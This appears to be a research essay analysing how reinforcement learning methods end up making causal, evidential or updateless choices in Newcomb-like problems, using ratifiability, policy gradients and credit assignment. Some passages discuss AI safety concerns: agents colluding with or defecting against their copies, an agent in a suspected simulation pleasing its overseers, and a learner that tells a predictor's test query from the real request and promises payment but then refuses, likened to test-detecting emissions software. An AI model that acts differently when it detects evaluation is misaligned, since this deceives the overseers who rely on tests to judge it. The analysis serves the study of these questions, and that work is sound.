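| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | two-box | two-box |
| Causal | Evidential | two-box | one-box |
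| Evidential | Causal | one-box | two-box |
| Evidential | Evidential | one-box | one-box |

If the overseer sees the money, the action gives it no further information about U. The causal and evidential formulas then produce the same score, and the agent uses its own decision theory to pursue the money. If the overseer sees only the action, the score depends on nothing else that the agent's choice could influence or be evidence about, so causal and evidential agents both pick the action with the higher score. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer always gives two-boxing 1,000 more than one-boxing.

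Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees that E[U | a, o] is the most accurate estimate of the utility achieved. But if the overseer sees only the agent's action and uses that estimate as the reward, the agent will one-box, which the overseer considers irrational. The overseer must therefore give up either accurate rewards or the behaviour it wants. Oesterheld advises designers who want the overseer to settle such questions to have it assign rewards before it makes new observations of the world, though less accurate rewards may slow learning.

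Oesterheld's model covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation. It leaves out learning, but the law of effect can be added to it. A learner that averages past scores chooses evidentially with respect to the score. In Newcomb's problem, if its overseer sees only the actions and scores them causally, the learner will two-box, however accurate the predictor is. So the evidential view holds for the reward the learner receives, which may rank the actions differently than the money does.

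### Conditioning on an action or on a whole policy

When an agent acts more than once, it can be evidential in two ways. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing over a fixed lifetime. A hidden state of the world may influence both what it observes and what it does. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from the history so far and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on the policy it will follow for the rest of its life. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal choice has only one form, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about anything earlier.

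In their example of the difference, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Petting a kitten is enjoyable, but it is also evidence of infection, so neither kind of evidential agent would do it. Before any kitten appears, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion in advance and goes to the doctor.

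A learner could end up making either action-evidential or policy-evidential choices, depending on how it computes its averages. Q-learning builds each estimate from the next reward and the best estimate for the situation that follows. If it keeps a separate estimate for every history, this matches the action-evidential calculation. A learner could instead take all past episodes whose later actions agree with a plan and average their remaining rewards, which would estimate the plan's policy-evidential value.

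The policy-evidential form is closer to updateless choice because it evaluates whole policies, including what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. But it still conditions on the history so far. Everitt and colleagues also require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that each action must still be the best one when the time comes to take it. In their example, an agent cannot make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Once it was raining, that action would usually not be the best one, so the agent would do something else.

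An updateless agent can follow plans that fail this test. In the hitchhiker problem, it reaches the city because it will pay there, even though paying is no longer the best action once it arrives. A policy-evidential agent cannot adopt this plan and refuses to pay, at least if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. The two evidential forms make the same choice when only one decision remains, so both pay on receiving the termite letter.

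Both forms also lead an agent to avoid information. Everitt and colleagues let the agent look into the opaque box before it chooses. Either evidential agent declines, because it would take both boxes once it knew what was inside. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it takes both boxes anyway. By their standard, which is to get the most utility, the best agent is indifferent to looking and takes one box.

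### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the action-evidential form into a theory for settings with several learning agents. Its "embedded Bayesian agent" assigns probabilities to possible universes, each of which specifies how both the environment and the agent behave. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns about its environment only from what it perceives, but the embedded agent also updates on its own actions, which can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, using its predictions of what it will perceive given each action. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to the causal form partly because current foundation models estimate such conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

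Their introductory game is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an AI agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that is certain its twin will choose as it does cooperates, because it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. More generally, if c is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, whichever choice that is, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2c and defecting has one of 3 − 2c, so the agent cooperates when c is above 0.75.

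The agent needs initial beliefs that connect its behaviour with that of other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that without this connection, it acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They think the connection is reasonable because AI systems often share a base model, and because agents that face similar tasks may arrive at similar strategies. They also prove that a standard formal prior that favours simple universes always contains such a connection. Roughly, this is because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

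The agent must also give every action a positive probability in its model of itself. Otherwise it would have to condition on an event of probability zero, as happens in the hitchhiker case when the driver predicts perfectly.

The main results concern repeated games in which the players know the payoffs and see each other's past actions. If each agent initially gives some positive probability to the true universe, including a correct description of itself, its predictions converge to the truth. The agents then converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Under additional conditions, they also converge to an approximate "embedded equilibrium", in which the policies are best responses given the actual similarities between the agents.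 In more general environments, where agents may see only part of what happens and may not know the payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium. Ordinary Bayesian agents in repeated games instead converge to approximate Nash equilibria, in which each policy is a best response with the others' policies held fixed.

These theorems are about idealized agents that plan with a predictive model, so they give only indirect support to the claim about learning from payoffs. Correct predictions also don't guarantee cooperation. An agent that always defects against its twin can predict every round correctly and still be wrong about what the twin would do if the agent cooperated, because it never observes such a round. Training on rewards can also lead away from evidential choices. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in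 twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), a language model learned to defect against its copies when the trainers graded each sampled choice against others in its group.

### Confounded data and exploration

Critics of evidential decision theory often cite the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often, so smoking appears to score worse under the evidential formula, even though quitting would not prevent cancer. A learner in this situation has confounded data. A hidden cause affects both the action and the return, so average returns don't show the action's effect. The kitten problem has the same structure, and Everitt and colleagues prefer it because everyone knows that real smoking does cause cancer.

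Suppose that 20% of people have the parasite, which costs 10, and that petting a kitten is worth 1. Hosts pet kittens 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. So half of those who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with about 6% of those who don't. The average payoff is −4 for those who pet and about −0.6 for those who don't. A learner that relied on these records would never pet a kitten, and would forgo a payoff of 1 each time it could have petted one.

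The usual reply is that a learner can generate its own data. If it decides at random whether to pet, the parasite cannot influence the decision, so 20% of petters and 20% of abstainers have it. The average payoff is then −1 for petting and −2 for abstaining, so the learner pets.

Exploration may not remove all of the bias if the parasite still affects the choices that the learner does not randomize. The learner can correct for this if it can observe its craving for kittens. If the parasite acts only through that craving, those who pet kittens are as likely to be infected as those who don't but have equally strong cravings. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

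Exploration also removes some of the correlations that evidential one-boxing depends on. Against a fresh-sample predictor, each exploratory draw works much like a causal intervention, as long as the learner's policy stays the same. But a same-sample predictor foresees exploratory draws too, so one-boxing is still correlated with a full box.

If the policy changes during training, the correlation can come back. Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability 0.9 in the first half of its episodes and 0.1 in the second half, and a fresh-sample predictor always reads the current policy. One-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14 in the first half, and the averages are 1 and 6 in the second, so two-boxing is better by 5 in both halves. But the learner did most of its one-boxing in the first half, when the box was usually full, so over all episodes one-boxing averages 8.2 and two-boxing only 6.8. A learner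 that weights all its past episodes equally would favour one-boxing at this point, while one that gives enough weight to recent episodes would favour two-boxing.

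## The view that crediting single actions gives causal choices

A learner that gives most weight to recent episodes compares its actions under a nearly fixed policy. Against a fresh-sample predictor, its averages then give the payoff of each action with the prediction held fixed, which is what a causal chooser would calculate. On a third view, most reinforcement learning works this way, so agents trained by the usual methods should two-box, refuse to pay the driver and refuse to pay after tails, even though other policies would earn more.

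### Environments that respond to probabilities

The Newcomblike decision processes of Bell and colleagues give this view a precise setting. Like a Markov decision process, such a process has states, actions, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and rules for the next state and the reward. But both rules also take the agent's whole policy as an input. The reward for two-boxing can therefore depend on how likely the agent was to two-box, and it is defined even if the agent's policy never two-boxes.

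Most of the results assume continuity: a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. Bell and colleagues think many real environments are like this. For example, a predictor may be unable to work out exact probabilities from the agent's source code, but it can run the code several times and count how often the agent one-boxes. The outcome then varies smoothly with the policy. The assumption fails if the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9 or more.

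The agents in the paper estimate action values and differ in how they turn the estimates into choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates. As a parameter called the temperature falls, the softmax agent picks the action with the highest estimate more often.

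### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes has the highest expected return, given that the environment responds to that policy. The word comes from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act it selects and hold that a decision is rational only if the act still looks best once one has decided. Here the policy corresponds to the decision and the sampled action to the act.

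With two actions, whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on the own-action effect ∂J/∂p at q = p, not on the prediction effect. A policy that randomizes is ratifiable only where the own-action effect is zero. Never taking the action is ratifiable if the effect is zero or negative at p = 0, and always taking it is ratifiable if the effect is zero or positive at p = 1. In opaque Newcomb, the effect is −5 at every p, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

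Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem requires that the probability of choosing an action whose estimated value is clearly below the highest goes to zero, and that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

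To prove this, suppose the policy converges and some action is worse than the best one by δ under the limiting policy. The estimates approach the true values, so the estimated gap is eventually at least δ/2. The probability that the learner takes the worse action then shrinks to zero, so the limiting policy gives that action probability zero.

Q-learning meets the condition on estimates in any continuous process if it stores a separate estimate for each state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate. Without endless exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the learner keeps taking are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, including always one-boxing, so a learner that stops exploring early could keep one-boxing.

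Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, but it may have several. In one of the paper's examples, the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that samples from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, and so is choosing a with probability ⅓. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that ends up always choosing b and getting 1, even though always choosing a would get it 2.

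### The drift to two-boxing

In opaque Newcomb with a fresh-sample predictor, one-boxing averages 10p and two-boxing averages 10p + 5, where p is the agent's current probability of one-boxing. If the policy changes slowly enough for the agent's value estimates to keep up, two-boxing stays 5 ahead, so p falls toward 0 and the agent's average return of 5 + 5p falls with it. For a learner that starts at p = 0.5, the average return falls from 7.5 toward 5, although always one-boxing would have earned 10.

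By the learner's estimates, each step of this decline is an improvement, because at the current p the agent would do better by two-boxing. The loss comes from the predictor's response to the new policy, which lowers the returns of both actions equally and so doesn't affect the comparison between them.

A same-sample predictor turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same learner, with settings and payoffs unchanged, learns to one-box.

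The theorem restricts where a learner can converge, but a learner might not converge at all, even in opaque Newcomb. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores 1% of the time, weights all past episodes equally, and has so far only one-boxed. Its estimate for one-boxing is about 9.9. When it first tries two-boxing, it almost certainly finds the box full and gets 15, so it now prefers two-boxing. The predictor responds immediately, and the next two episodes probably return 5 each. This lowers the average for two-boxing to 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

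Each later trial of two-boxing sets off another brief switch. The learner one-boxes in roughly 98% of episodes and earns about 9.9 on average, against a predictor that has access only to the learner's action probabilities. It avoids the drift because its estimates mix episodes from different policies. If it had started by two-boxing, it would nearly always have found the box empty when it occasionally tried one-boxing, and it would probably have kept two-boxing.

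Bell and colleagues also prove that when exploration fades, any actions an ε-greedy learner takes with positive long-run frequency must be equally good when played all the time. Always one-boxing is worth 10 and always two-boxing is worth 5, so if the frequencies settle, the learner must take one action in almost all episodes, but it could be either action. The prediction that value-based learners will two-box is therefore safest for learners whose policies change gradually.

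### Learners that never settle

Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Gibbard and Harper posed in 1976, shows why some learners cannot converge. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the agent will choose and will wait there, so the agent survives only if the prediction is wrong. When Death knows only the agent's probabilities, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent cannot converge to this policy because it always strongly favours one action.

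To test softmax agents, the researchers made the problem asymmetric. Meeting Death in Aleppo earned 5 instead of 0, while escaping still earned 10. With p as the probability of going to Aleppo,

J(p,q) = p(10 − 5q) + (1 − p)10q.

The own-action effect is 10 − 15q and the prediction effect is 10 − 15p, so both are zero at p = q = ⅔. The only ratifiable policy is therefore also the best one, worth about 6.67.

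In episode n the agent's temperature was n to the power −k, so a larger k meant faster cooling. The researchers counted a run as converged if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 episodes. This threshold is between the 5 earned by always fleeing and the 6.67 earned by the ratifiable policy. They ran 20,000 trials for each cooling rate, and 510,000 for each of the closely spaced rates between k = 0.5 and k = 0.55, where the curve had a kink. Agents converged reliably if they cooled slowly enough. So a softmax learner can find a policy that requires randomizing, but whether it does depends on the cooling rate, which is not part of the decision problem.

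The second experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, softmax agents whose temperature fell slowly did not settle on a policy. Five ε-greedy agents that explored 1% of the time rotated through the moves in cycles that grew longer. An agent that mostly plays rock faces an opponent that mostly plays rock, so it learns that paper wins and switches to paper. The opponent then mostly plays paper too, so the agent learns to switch to scissors. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent can converge here. They have proved non-convergence for another three-action problem, designed so that a softmax agent near the only ratifiable policy learns to move away from it.

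Learning can converge to a ratifiable policy even if that policy has a low expected return. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, convergence would have been bad for the agent, because the only ratifiable policy plays each move a third of the time and averages −3, the lowest expected return of any policy. Always playing the same move draws every time and averages 0. The ε-greedy agents, which nearly always play a single move at any given time, average about −0.09.

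### Policy gradients and reward-seeking agents

The paper covers only learners that estimate action values and leaves open how policy gradients behave. For a single decision, let p be a logistic function of a parameter θ, as in a network that chooses between two actions. The expected change in θ is then proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two actions' average returns. In opaque Newcomb with a fresh-sample predictor, this product is −5p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1.

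A basic policy-gradient method is arguably a better case for the causal view than Q-learning is. It uses only episodes from the current policy and then discards them, so it has no old estimates that could set off the cycle described above. It drifts to two-boxing even when it starts at p = 0.99, though slowly at first because p(1 − p) is small there.

A similar claim appears in a comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), a post about short-sighted agents. The post proposes a "dumb decision theory" to keep AI systems from cooperating with copies of themselves or with agents they can only reason about. An agent with this theory would defect against its copies, break its side of any deal with such agents, never doubt which situation it is in, refuse counterfactual muggings, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets the conditions on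 copies, deals and muggings, and may meet the one on doubt. It fails the last because a causal agent can expect to do better by changing how it decides.

The comment considers which of these properties training would produce, and concludes that policy-gradient training gives reward-seeking agents an incentive to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, counterfactual muggings and Parfit's hitchhiker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a classic reward-seeker as one that wants high reward on the current episode. According to the comment, some collusion would be likely if selection acted on whole policies, as in population-based training, but not under current methods, provided that developers train the agents in sufficiently similar multi-agent environments.

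The comment does not derive its claim, but the own-action effects support it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an AI agent, cooperating averages 2q and defecting averages 1 + 2q, where q is the other copy's probability of cooperating. If the copies draw their actions independently, defecting averages 1 more than cooperating whatever q is, and training moves both copies from a return of 2 to a return of 1. The language model that learned to defect against its copies fits this prediction. In counterfactual mugging, the effect of paying is −0.5, as long as training credits only the real agent's choice after tails.

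The hitchhiker is a weaker case because the own-action effect there is −p. An agent that pays less often also reaches the city less often, so it gets fewer chances to learn that refusing saves money, and the pressure to refuse fades as p falls. If the driver foresees every draw, there is no such pressure.

All this concerns what training rewards, and an agent may still reason differently in situations that its training did not cover. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted thinking. In the post's example, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode seems bound to press. But if it believes that its predecessor reasoned as it does, it may take its own decision not to press as evidence that the predecessor didn't press either. If all the agents press, each episode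 after the first yields −9, compared with 0 if none of them do.

The commenter makes the claims about defection only "given relevant training environments" and is less confident about the rest of the list. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might try to please whoever runs it, and the commenter expects training to exert little or no pressure against this. The commenter also doubts that training could guarantee that an agent never changes its decision theory.

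### When learning from experience is causal

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) draw on causal inference research to make a more general argument for the causal view. They argue that an agent learning from its own actions can treat ordinary averages as causal effects, because the two differ only if the data are confounded, and an agent that acts for itself has access to the causes of its own actions.

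Their example is an athlete who shoots if and only if healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the athlete is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. The athlete has an even chance of being healthy, and the goalkeeper has an even chance of being fit. From close range, a healthy athlete's shots score half the time, and they would score just as often if the athlete were made to shoot, so the athlete's data are not confounded. A coach who can't see the athlete's health records the same success rate of one half. But if the coach ordered a shot from close range without knowing whether the athlete was healthy, it would score only a quarter of the time, so the coach's data are confounded.

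This rests on the formal result that E[R | a, o] equals E[R | do(a), o] whenever o includes all the direct causes of the action. A predictor can break this condition, depending on what it foresees. The condition holds in effect when the agent's policy is fixed and the predictor draws a fresh sample from it. The policy influences both the action and the prediction, but it is the same in every episode, and the remaining cause of the action is random noise that the predictor does not share.

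A same-sample predictor that shares the agent's random seed creates the kind of hidden influence that the argument excludes. The seed determines both the draw and the contents of the box, and the learner does not observe it. One-boxing averages 5 more than two-boxing, although taking the second box as well would still gain 5 in any given case.

Changes to the policy can have the same effect. Schulte and Poupart extend their claim to agents that store old episodes in a buffer and learn from all of them, because the earlier policies acted on the same observations as the current one. That seems right for ordinary environments. But when a predictor reads each version of the policy, the version influences both the action and the contents of the box, and a standard buffer does not record which version acted. The ε-greedy learner that mostly one-boxed succeeded because of this kind of confounding.

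### Imagined alternatives

Training can also use returns that the agent never received. According to Casper (2020), *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, an agent that learns only from what happened moves toward evidential choice, while one that also learns from what would have happened otherwise moves toward causal choice. Casper says it is enough for the agent to imagine these alternatives.

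In opaque Newcomb with a same-sample predictor, an agent gets 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so it would learn to one-box from actual returns alone. If training also credits the action not taken with the return it would have brought given the same box contents, two-boxing gets 15 when the agent one-boxes, and one-boxing gets 0 when the agent two-boxes. Two-boxing is then credited with 5 more than one-boxing in every episode, so the agent learns to two-box and earns 5.

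The result depends on how training estimates the return of the action the agent didn't take. A model that has learned to predict the return from the action alone would assign two-boxing a return of 5, because two-boxing has always returned 5, and the agent would keep one-boxing. Casper's claim holds only if the estimate keeps the contents of the box fixed.

Schulte and Poupart draw a related distinction between "what-if" and "hindsight" questions. A "what-if" question is about what another action would probably bring, and in unconfounded online learning it can be answered from the ordinary averages. A "hindsight" question also takes into account the actual outcome, and answering it requires a causal model even in that setting. The agent that has just received 10 and imagines 15 is using hindsight. Researchers have proposed adding imagined experiences of this sort to training data, so the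 case is not purely theoretical.

The other half of Casper's claim is too broad. Against a fresh-sample predictor, a learner whose policy changes gradually learns to two-box from actual returns alone, and imagined returns would only confirm that choice. Casper also applies the claim to the smoking lesion, saying that an agent that learned only from facts would give up smoking. As in the kittens example, this is true of an agent that learns from other people's records but not of one that randomizes its own choices.

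### The assumptions that separate the three views

Consider a learner that compares single actions by the rewards that follow them, keeps exploring, and changes its policy gradually. What it learns still depends on the predictor:

| Problem | Fresh-sample predictor | Same-sample predictor | Ex ante optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | refuse, if the driver sometimes errs | pay |
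| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |

In the fresh-sample entry for XOR blackmail, the sender's letter may be false. Paying then costs 1,000 and is no longer evidence about the termites.

The causal and evidential views describe the same learner facing different predictors. The causal view assumes that the prediction is unrelated to the agent's draw and that the compared episodes come from nearly the same policy. The evidential view assumes that actions and predictions remain correlated in the learner's data, because the predictor foresees the draw or because the data mix different agents or versions of one agent.

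The view that training selects whole policies instead assumes that the rewards a policy earns through the prediction count for or against the choices the predictor foresaw, including rewards in branches where the agent is never asked to choose. Casper suggests that crediting each choice with the reward of its whole episode partly achieves this. The view also assumes that the predictor responds to the policy that training is scoring, and that later learning within the observed branch does not undo the result.

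## Whether reward in one branch is credited to choices in another

In counterfactual mugging, developers can have the coin land heads in half of the training episodes and tails in the other half. The average return then covers both branches, as the whole-policy view requires. But this does not determine what the agent learns to do after tails, because the reward of 10 arrives after heads, where the agent makes no choice. That reward can make the agent more likely to pay after tails only if the training method uses it to adjust the probability of paying.

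An evolution strategy needs only the right mix of episodes, because it scores each altered policy by its total return. A policy-gradient method goes through the sampled actions one at a time, so it also needs a rule for which rewards to credit to each.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how the same division split research on classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these systems, simple rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Worthless rules could accumulate credit by activating useful ones, and a rival school abandoned local credit and instead evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a unit. Developers of language models now have many credit-assignment methods to choose from. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey, covers 21 methods for reasoning, 31 for agentic or mixed tasks and 4 for several agents.

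### Crediting actions with the whole return

Casper sorts training methods by whether they credit an action with rewards that came before it. An agent that learns to maximize only present and future rewards becomes "updateful", meaning that it does what looks best after its observation. Q-learning and policy gradients that use reward-to-go both train agents this way. If a policy-gradient method instead credits each action with the whole episode's reward, Casper expects the agent to learn a form of updateless behaviour, because training then optimizes the policy as a whole. Casper considers this clear and gives no calculation.

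Parfit's hitchhiker is a good test because the agent gets a reward of 10 for being rescued before it chooses whether to pay, and a reward of −1 afterwards if it pays. Reward-to-go counts only the rewards that come after the choice, so it leaves out the 10 that the whole return includes.

A policy gradient multiplies the credited reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes with p. This rate is 1/p for paying and −1/(1 − p) for refusing. The average over all episodes is the slope that training follows. (A network adjusts its internal parameters and not p itself, but for a single yes-or-no choice this only multiplies the slope by a positive factor.)

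Against a fresh-sample driver, the agent reaches the city with probability q, whatever it is going to draw there. With reward-to-go, it gets −1 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the slope is

q × [p × (1/p) × (−1) − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × 0] = −q.

With the whole return, the credited amounts are 9 and 10, and the slope is q × (9 − 10) = −q again.

With a same-sample driver, the agent reaches the city only in the share p of episodes in which it will pay. The slope is p × (1/p) × (−1) = −1 with reward-to-go and p × (1/p) × 9 = +9 with the whole return.

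| Driver | Slope with reward-to-go | Slope with whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-sample | −q | −q |
| Same-sample | −1 | +9 |

Casper's claim therefore holds in the second row but not in the first. In the second row, the expected return against this driver is 9p, so +9 is also the true slope. In the first row, the true slope is 10 − 2p when q = p, and both rules leave out the prediction effect.

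### Why earlier rewards usually cancel

The first row follows from a standard theorem, proved in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, that rewards received before an action drop out of the average policy gradient. Suppose the agent has received an earlier reward and then pays with probability p. The average rate of change is p × (1/p) − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) = 0, so the earlier reward contributes nothing on average, however large it is. It does add noise in any single episode, so the lecture notes *Policy Gradients* recommend reward-to-go, on the grounds that an action cannot affect the rewards before it.

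The proof requires that the past give no extra information about the agent's draw. OpenAI gives the example of someone who chooses each morning, with equal chance, between jogging and going to work early. Knowing what happened before the choice leaves the odds at 50-50, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out the jog. With a same-sample driver, the past also reveals the draw, because an agent that has reached the city is certain to pay. The average rate of change given a rescue is then 1/p instead of 0, so the earlier reward adds p × (1/p) × 10 = 10 to the slope, raising it from −1 to +9. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes policy gradients as assuming "linear causality, with future actions never responsible for past rewards", and a same-sample driver violates that assumption.

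So crediting the whole return helps only if the prediction is correlated with the sampled action beyond what the policy already determines. Even a weak correlation can be enough. If the driver foresees the sampled action in a tenth of episodes and takes its own sample in the rest, the slope with the whole return is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9p = 0.9(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1.

The difference between the two rules also depends on when the environment gives its rewards, even if the total stays the same. If the agent receives its entire score at the end of the episode, as language-model agents often do, the reward-to-go in the city includes the 10, and the two columns of the table are identical.

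### Rewards that never fall in one episode

Crediting the whole return cannot help the agent learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, the episode's only reward is −1 if the agent pays or 0 if it refuses, so the slope is 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5 under either rule. This holds even if the predictor foresees the agent's draw, because the predictor acts on its forecast only after heads, and in those episodes the agent takes no action that training could credit.

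Developers could try to repair this by putting one heads round and one tails round in each episode and crediting the choice on tails with the whole episode's return. If the predictor foresees the action the agent actually samples on tails, paying returns 9 and refusing returns 0, so the slope is +9. If the predictor instead draws its own sample, the agent is as likely to receive the 10 when it refuses as when it pays, so the slope is −1. Longer episodes therefore aren't enough, because whole-return credit can favor paying only if the 10 is correlated with the agent's actual choice.

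### Crediting the predictor's query

There is a more reliable way to get the 10 to count. On heads, the predictor may call the policy, show it the request for money and see what it answers. A recorded query is such a call that the training algorithm stores as one of the agent's own actions and credits with the reward that follows. The slope then has two parts:

- The query after heads contributes 0.5 × p × (1/p) × 10 = +5.
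- The real choice after tails contributes 0.5 × p × (1/p) × (−1) = −0.5.

Refusals earn 0 in both places, so the total is +4.5, the full slope of J(p,p). Reward-to-go is enough here because the 10 comes after the query. Recording queries also corrects the slope in the hitchhiker problem when the driver uses a fresh sample. The query contributes 10 − p, the value of a rescue minus the expected payment, and the choice in the city contributes −p. These add up to the true slope, 10 − 2p.

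The formal reason comes from a result by Tewolde and colleagues about agents that forget. For such an agent, the gradient of expected return is a sum over all the decision points the agent cannot tell apart, whether simulated or real. A training algorithm that credits only the real choice omits the term for the simulated one.

In practice, many things can prevent a query from being recorded. An outsider who runs a copy of the agent adds nothing to the agent's training data. A predictor that inspects the weights or reads old transcripts may never query the agent. Standard methods also do not account for the missing term. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most work on reinforcement learning ignores the effect that a deployed policy has on its environment.

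The agent must also be unable to distinguish the query from the real request. If it can tell them apart, it learns a separate probability for each. Training raises the probability of saying yes to the predictor, with a slope of +5, and lowers the probability of actually paying, with a slope of −0.5. The agent learns to promise payment and then refuse, which earns it an average of 5 instead of 4.5. Tewolde and colleagues mention a similar case outside AI, the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

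### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail shows that a same-sample predictor and whole-return credit together do not always produce updateless choices, though the hitchhiker might suggest that they do. Let p be the owner's probability of paying on receiving the letter, and let the sender foresee the owner's draw. An episode can go in four ways, and each contributes to the slope its chance times its return times the rate for the draw, which is 1/p for paying and −1/(1 − p) for refusing.

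| House | Draw | Letter | Chance | Return | Contribution to slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pay | Yes | 0.99p | −1,000 | −990 |
| Termites | Refuse | Yes | 0.01(1 − p) | −1,000,000 | +10,000 |
| Termites | Pay | No | 0.01p | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |
| Sound | Refuse | No | 0.99(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |

If training credits only real decisions, it uses the two rows in which a letter comes. The slope is −990 + 10,000 = +9,010, so the owner learns to pay, the evidential choice. If training also credits the draws the sender foresaw without sending a letter, the third row cancels the second. The slope is then −990, and the owner learns to refuse, the updateless choice.

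The timing of rewards matters here too. If the environment records the termite loss before the letter arrives, reward-to-go excludes that loss, and the slope is −990 even when training credits only real decisions. Whole-return credit includes the loss, which changes the slope to +9,010. In this version, reward-to-go leads to the updateless choice and whole-return credit leads to the evidential one, the reverse of what Casper expects. Casper, too, regards paying as a mistake in this problem.

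Training should also count each draw only once. When the sender shares the owner's random seed, the sender's query and the owner's reply are the same draw. An algorithm that stored them as two actions and credited each with the whole return would count the letter rows twice. The slope would be −990 + 9,010 = +8,020, and the owner would learn to pay despite the recorded query.

With a fresh-sample sender, the letter comes with probability 0.01(1 − q) + 0.99q, regardless of what the owner later draws. Paying is no longer evidence about termites, so the termite losses cancel and the slope is −1,000 times the probability of a letter, or −500 at q = 0.5.

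### Baselines

Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return for the same observation, from each return, so that training makes an action more likely only if it did better than usual. This reduces noise, and it ordinarily leaves the average slope unchanged because, given the observation, the rates for paying and refusing average to zero, which is also why earlier rewards cancel.

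This reasoning fails against a same-sample driver. Everyone who reaches the city pays and gets 9, so the average return for that observation is 9, and each payment receives a credit of 9 − 9 = 0. The slope of +9 therefore becomes 0. So does the slope of −1 with reward-to-go, which came from the reward being negative and not from any comparison with refusing.

If the driver makes mistakes, the baseline makes the slope slightly negative instead of zero. Suppose the driver misjudges 1% of draws. Without a baseline, the slope with the whole return is 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 10 = +8.81. At p = 0.5, 99% of the agents that reach the city pay and get a return of 9, while 1% refuse and get 10. Subtracting the average return of 9.01 gives payments a credit of −0.01 and refusals a credit of +0.99. The slope becomes 0.99 × (−0.01) − 0.01 × 0.99, or about −0.02, so the agent slowly learns to refuse.

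Even without a baseline, the slope of +9 depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the designer scores death in the desert as −10 and rescue as 0, which leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged. A payer's total return is then −1, and an agent left in the desert makes no choice that training could credit with the −10, so the slope is −1. If training also credits the draws that the driver foresaw, the refusals contribute (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × (−10) = +10, and the slope is +9 again. It stays at +9 wherever the zero is, because training then credits every draw, not only those that led to a rescue.

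In XOR blackmail, subtracting a baseline makes the mistake worse. At p = 0.5, a letter arrives in half of all episodes, and the average return in those episodes is −10,990. Subtracting this average from the returns for the real decisions raises the slope toward paying from 9,010 to about 19,780. In both problems, using the average return for the same observation as the baseline moves the learner toward the evidential choice, which is to refuse to pay the driver and to pay the letter's sender.

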